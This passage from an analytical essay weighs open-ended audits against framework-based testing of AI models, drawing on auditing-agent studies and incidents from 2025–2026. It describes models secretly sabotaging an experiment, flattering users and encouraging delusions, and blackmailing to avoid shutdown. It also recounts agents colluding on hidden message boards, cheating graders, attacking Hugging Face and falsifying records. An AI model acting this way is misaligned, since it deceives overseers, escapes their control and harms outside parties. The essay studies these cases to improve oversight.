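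Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found a model's hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts and tended to stick with its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same auditing game while developing the agent. Another agent, built to hold hundreds of varied conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review many transcripts.

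In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless ones. For each audit, Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right. Guessing by coin toss would do that once in 32 tries on average.

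The automated report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but the software averaged thousands of scores, which hid that evidence. The researcher found it by reading high-scoring transcripts, including many that the judge had marked as bizarre. The scores were useful for deciding what to read, because reading every transcript from one model would have taken 35 hours at a minute each.

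This is good evidence that an audit can catch a model that doesn't try to hide its sabotage. It is weaker evidence that an audit can find harms nobody has named, because the scoring included a dimension called "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic" before the search began.

### How much the seeds decide

The clearest evidence on seeds comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. When it could also read the results of a Petri search that used the standard seeds, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 percent.

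Most of those seeds concerned high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The Petri results still helped with some behaviours. The investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs with the results, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the results, compared with 60 without them.

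Success rose much more, to between 52 and 58 percent, when another model wrote many different prompts for the investigator's tools. The same tools without the extra prompts had made no difference. The gains came mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were modest on models that had learned it from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the more thorough of two kinds of training against confessing.

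People have to supply much of that variety. Anthropic warns that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though they are good at varying one that a person has written. It advises people writing seeds to think broadly, read about real incidents and talk to colleagues. That is sensible, but Karnofsky put together his list of known threats the same way, so the search can end up with the same blind spots.

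The scoring dimensions also limit a search, though less severely. Petri's judge has broad categories for anything misaligned or worth attention, and the label for bizarre behaviour helped expose the saboteurs. A transcript can score highly on these categories even if nobody predicted its contents. But a harm that looks ordinary in every conversation, such as a small but constant political slant, could still score low in all of them.

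### What the searches turned up

In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Its scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, using a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 seeds. Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with bombs or attacks on sporting events when their instructions encouraged it, usually after a simple request.

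All the models also sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. They usually began by disagreeing and suggesting help, then became supportive a few turns later. A test with one question and one answer would miss this change.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to explore simulated workplaces where a failure would do harm. In one scenario, an AI company planned an experiment that its AI research agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a file with zeros, so that training appeared normal but the experiment did nothing. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once in 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors.

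Using a model inside a company can also serve as a search for new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring.

| Search | Finding | What kind of finding it was |
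|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Petri pilot | Deception, undermining oversight, help with misuse | Known failures |
| Bowman and colleagues | Help with bombs and attacks | Another instance of a known failure |
| Bowman and colleagues | Encouragement of delusions | Unlisted harm |
| Lynch and colleagues | Secret interference with an experiment | New route to an autonomy threat |
| Lynch and colleagues | Help with hiding fraud | Unlisted harm, but a familiar crime |
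| OpenAI's internal use | Failures on long tasks that tests had missed | Probably a new route to an autonomy threat |
| Lu and colleagues | Mistakes in arithmetic and instructions | Known failures |

The encouragement of delusions comes closest to a new category of harm, but someone had probably thought of it before the search. In the clearest example from the exercise, a cancer patient suspects an oncologist of poisoning them. In one of the sample seeds that Anthropic later published with Petri, the auditor plays a patient who believes much the same thing and may be paranoid. Even if the idea wasn't new, the search was useful because it showed that the harm occurred in models from both companies and how it developed over a conversation.

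In very long conversations, Claude models sometimes drifted into intense gratitude and spiritual proclamations, and the other models occasionally did the same. This looks like the least planned of the findings, and Bowman and colleagues call it "more interesting than concerning".

The most dangerous behaviour in these searches fell within the known threats. The risk that models will help with attacks is already a reason to test them, and people who worry about autonomy threats expect secret sabotage. Nearly all of this behaviour occurred in simulations. Only OpenAI's finding came from real use, and it was serious enough to interrupt that use. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know how it would behave in a real company.

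### Noise, thresholds and mild findings

A fair criticism of open-ended search is that it produces a lot of material nobody can act on. Judge models are inconsistent. In Anthropic's early experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the scores had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. AI investigators also follow false leads, as Sheshadri and colleagues found when some of their tools produced false signs of misalignment. Automation has made the conversations easy to produce, but an experienced person still has to read the important ones.

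A search also does not produce a number that fits an if-then commitment. A model's average score for deception depends on how many seeds give it a chance to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. A developer could raise or lower the score by changing the seeds, so a promise to delay release at a certain score would mean very little. OpenAI's old rating for unknown unknowns had a similar weakness.

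The usual reply is that the threshold can come later, once a search has found something specific to measure. This has happened several times. Petri's whistleblowing transcripts led to controlled experiments, and OpenAI turned its model's failures into new tests. Earlier simulations in which models blackmailed people to avoid shutdown became a standard evaluation, on which Anthropic has since reported substantial progress. OpenAI also paused access because of what its staff had seen, apparently without needing a score.

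Search results need that follow-up anyway, because a broad search gives each behaviour only a few runs. If a model sabotages nothing in 20 runs, the 95 percent interval for its sabotage rate still extends to about 16 percent. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by their rates, because they adjusted the scenarios while working with only some of the models.

The more serious objection is that most findings are mild. If a few enormous events account for most of the total harm, a hundred mild discoveries may be worth less than a small improvement in biological safeguards. Supporters of exploration can correctly answer that mild results don't rule out a rare and terrible harm, because most searches would miss it. But that gives no reason to think more searching would find it. The record so far supports searching for new routes to autonomy threats better than it supports searching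 for new categories of threat.

Some search may still be worthwhile even if it seldom finds anything serious, because it can take little money or time. The 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o invented cost about $133, at $0.10 each, and the blind test of five models took two hours of a researcher's time after the automated runs. But these figures are a poor reason to give search a large share of the budget, because they leave out the scarce expert time needed to write good seeds and confirm what a search finds.

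### A comparison on equal budgets

None of these experiments compares the harm that open-ended search and targeted testing uncover on the same budget. Sheshadri and colleagues compare tools for one kind of search, and Treutlein and colleagues test a single procedure.

The blind auditing game could provide a fair comparison between framework-based testing and open-ended search. An independent group would plant faults in a set of models, some inside the tracked categories and some outside, and rate the severity of each in advance. It would leave other models unaltered to measure false alarms. Auditors would be randomly assigned to write tests from a published framework, search freely, or divide their time between the two, with the same staff hours, computing power and access. Recording each group's findings after one, two and four days would show how quickly the returns fell.

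If one method finds 30 percent of the faults and the other finds 50 percent, the study would need about 90 audits by each method for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At two working days per audit, comparing just these two methods would take one person about a year and a half, which is much less work than the Active Site trial took.

The organisers would have to report listed and unlisted faults separately, because otherwise they could decide the winner by planting more of one kind. Even a perfect version would measure only how productive each method is, not how much unlisted harm exists in the world.

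Planted faults may also differ from accidental ones. A second version of the study could use older models whose faults were discovered after release. Human auditors would remember the news, so this version could use an AI auditor whose training data predates the discovery. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, explore a version of Llama released in July 2024. Such an auditor would be weaker than the ones developers use now, so the study would probably underestimate what a current search can find.

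## What incidents with deployed systems show

Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what goes wrong when hundreds of millions of people use a model, or when a developer runs thousands of copies of one at once. Planted faults can't show this, though they can show how well auditors search. For each incident, it is possible to check whether a framework listed the harm and whether a test covered it. The incidents can't be used to estimate what share of harm is unlisted, because they are well-publicised cases.

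### The flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

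None of OpenAI's tracked categories covered flattery, and no launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Yet OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

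Before each launch, experienced staff at OpenAI talk to the model informally, which is close to open-ended search, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test scores looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. Four days later, after watching early use, OpenAI began a full rollback. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and nobody knows how many of them the update hurt.

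Testers working without a checklist noticed something that the measurements missed, as supporters of exploration would predict. Their unease was vague, and OpenAI launched the model anyway because two sets of metrics looked good. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good. That partly answers the objection that search results don't fit if-then commitments, though OpenAI did not specify how much unease is enough to block a launch. OpenAI also added tests for flattery, which it could have done earlier without any search.

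### Users in crisis

During 2025, news reports described people whose delusions had grown in long conversations with chatbots, and in August the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap somewhat. Even with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that spring, these rates would mean about 350,000 people in the first group and 750,000 in each of the others.

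Such small percentages are hard to measure. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Of every 10,000 users, it will flag about 17, and about 10 of those will be false alarms. Clinicians who rated the model's replies also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

The figures cover people in distress who use ChatGPT, whether or not it made them worse, and many would have been ill anyway. If bad replies gravely harmed 1 in 100 of the 350,000, that would be 3,500 people, enough to reach the "thousands" in OpenAI's severity condition for tracking. OpenAI gives no estimate of that fraction, the most important number for deciding how much effort the problem deserves.

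Work on the problem seems to have helped quickly. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and retrained its model. On over 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 92 percent for the October version. These scores probably exaggerate the gain, because OpenAI used the same definitions of a good reply to guide training and grade the results. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies. Even this smaller improvement fits what allocation theory predicts for the first serious effort on a neglected harm.

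OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm. It then added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to the tests for future models, without making either a tracked category. In a later post on recognising risks that become clear only over a long conversation, OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. Karnofsky expected work on known threats to help with unknown ones, but this work on newly recognised threats may also help with known ones.

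### Sexualised images

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so, and its replies were public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in January.

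xAI's framework dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so this harm was unlisted. It was hardly unforeseen, because people had been making such images with other AI tools for years. A tester could have found the problem with a few requests. The case is therefore poor evidence for open-ended search but good evidence for testing harms that other people have already described. A framework that asks only about catastrophes gives a developer no reason to run those few requests.

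### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded with a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also exaggerated some of its findings, so the hackers had to check them. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify the account.

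Supporters of concentrating on known threats can easily cite this case. Cyberattacks were on every major list of threats, and within a few years of the first frameworks a state appeared to be using AI to carry them out. Anthropic had tested its models' hacking skills before release, though without a threshold, and this did not stop the campaign. Anthropic found it in September by monitoring how customers used the model.

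### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

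The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but in their messages they assumed that the automated scorer would reject an answer reached in the wrong way, which OpenAI's scorer did not check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

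METR's account is the best independent evidence available, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

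The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists a smaller case from late October. While Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, was testing publicly available frontier models, its agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The case involved three events, and Epoch AI had neither approved the first nor been warned of it.

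Both incidents arose from safety tests. A test can therefore cause harm as well as prevent it, and an estimate of its marginal return should subtract the harm it causes. Open-ended search has the same problem if researchers give capable agents realistic tools and let them explore.

| Incident | Size | Did the developer track the category? | Did tests cover this form of harm? | How it came to light |
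|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 500 million weekly users, for several days | No | No, though some testers felt uneasy | Early use after launch |
| ChatGPT users in crisis, 2025 | 0.07 to 0.15% of weekly users, by type of distress | No | Suicide and self-harm only | Press, a lawsuit, then OpenAI's data |
| Grok images, early 2026 | About 3 million images in 11 days | No | Unclear | Public posts on X |
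| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 targets, a few breached | Listed, without a threshold | Hacking skill, but not a customer's whole campaign | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 agents, dozens of servers | Cyber yes, long-range autonomy no | Hacking skill, but not unauthorised teamwork | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an OpenAI alert |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Three events at one organisation | Cyber widely listed, but a testing firm ran the agents | The harm arose during a test | Epoch AI's report |

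### Did anyone anticipate the Hugging Face breach?

METR had foreseen this kind of event. Early in 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside four developers, including OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to grow within months.

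METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases from before July in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved some deception. None of the agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thought routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". OpenAI had such monitoring but didn't apply it to the ExploitGym runs. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors using the investigation's findings.

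The form of the breach was much harder to foresee. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that one of METR's investigators had wrong when she began work, after the attack was public. She had expected a few separate escapes, but hundreds of agents had worked together. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and she had believed the agents wanted answer keys. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and that agents tried to falsify records of their actions. Few people knew more about the subject, so her surprise is good evidence that a better brainstorm would not have produced an accurate description of the breach in advance.

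Ordinary tests would probably have missed it too. Investigators found four message boards on OpenAI's internal system. If 20,000 agents ran, that is one board for every 5,000 agents. At that rate, 1,000 separate test runs would produce no board 82 percent of the time, for the same reason that a drug trial with 1,000 patients misses rare liver failure. Even a tester who saw one agent leave a note would not see what happens when hundreds of others find it. The calculation is crude, since agents that found a board had less reason to start another, but it suggests this behaviour shows up only at a scale few tests reach.

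The thresholds didn't describe the setting either. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes what a model can do. In July, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI was still running the kind of test that helps it decide which safeguards a model needs, so it had left off many of the safeguards that protect customers. At least for hacking ability, testing whether a model has reached a threshold now requires strong safeguards before the test as well as after it.

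Blanchette and Vaast read the breach as a failure of anticipation, which fits the evidence on scale and teamwork. The Breakthrough Journal article describes a more familiar failure, in which training had rewarded undetected cheating and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment with the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI confirms much of this. It found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

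That factor is reassuring, but it applies to individual agents. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, the attack might never have started, or seven might have been enough to recruit others. METR traces the main board to a single agent.

The same writers say that all the high-profile incidents involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The first claim is too strong. METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use. The second claim may still be true, because 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's pre-release reports, so the users were probably often Anthropic's own staff.

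Much of the blame belongs to OpenAI's failure to get warnings to the right people, which neither reading puts at the centre. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. By late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The staff who responded fixed the immediate security problems and allowed the tests to resume, because the leaders in charge didn't know what the other team had seen. Agents rebuilt the board on the day the repair was finished. In the terms used for asbestos and Three Mile Island, this was an unheeded warning that reached the wrong people within a single company.

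The incident partly supports both sides. Autonomy threats were real and near, as supporters of concentration had said, and OpenAI could have prevented the breach by applying tools it already had. Supporters of exploration can point out that nobody had described a swarm of cheating agents, and that the first useful evidence came from someone noticing odd behaviour. But more searching would have added little unless OpenAI had also made someone responsible for acting on the findings. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run.

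Cotra is more alarmed. She considers the breach more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover, and thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside a developer. Nobody can check the "more than halfway" judgment, because there is no scale to measure it on. But if her prediction about hidden deployments is right, the breach is a reason to put much more effort into autonomy threats, including forms that no threshold describes.

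### What the incident databases count

Databases of reported incidents show a very different mix of harms from the frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, sorted into the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated. It reports that systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of the incidents, and that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies few incidents as cyberattacks, even among those caused by malicious people.

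The known threats must therefore make up well under half of recorded incidents, and probably only a small fraction. This is compatible with the experts' severity ranking, because the experts were judging how bad things could get by 2030, while the databases record what journalists and victims have noticed so far.

Reported AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October, Booth (2026) reported in TIME. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1828. Some of the growth is an artefact of the editors' methods, since Atherton warns that they sometimes add older cases in batches. One recent batch included a cluster of reports from Kosovo.

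Counts also depend heavily on what qualifies for inclusion. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards from news reports, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Language models assign the MIT labels because there are too many reports for people to classify. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparing those labels with experts' judgments.

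Databases built from news reports over-represent newsworthy harms. They list a deepfake of a well-known surgeon selling fake medicine but usually omit cases where a chatbot slowly deepens someone's delusions, although OpenAI's estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands of its users may be at risk each week. Failures inside AI companies are also easy to miss, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that developers didn't report or didn't catch. The databases therefore undercount both unlisted harms and autonomy threats, and there is no way to tell which they undercount more.

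Even a complete count of incidents would be a poor guide to expected harm. If the 1,600 incidents did an average of $1 million of damage each, the total would be $1.6 billion. One more cyberattack as costly as NotPetya would do about six times that much damage.

The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe is also weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. On the biosecurity specialists' median forecasts, avoiding a large human-caused epidemic for four years would be about 99 percent likely without highly capable AI models and 94 percent likely with them, so a few years without one would be expected in either case.
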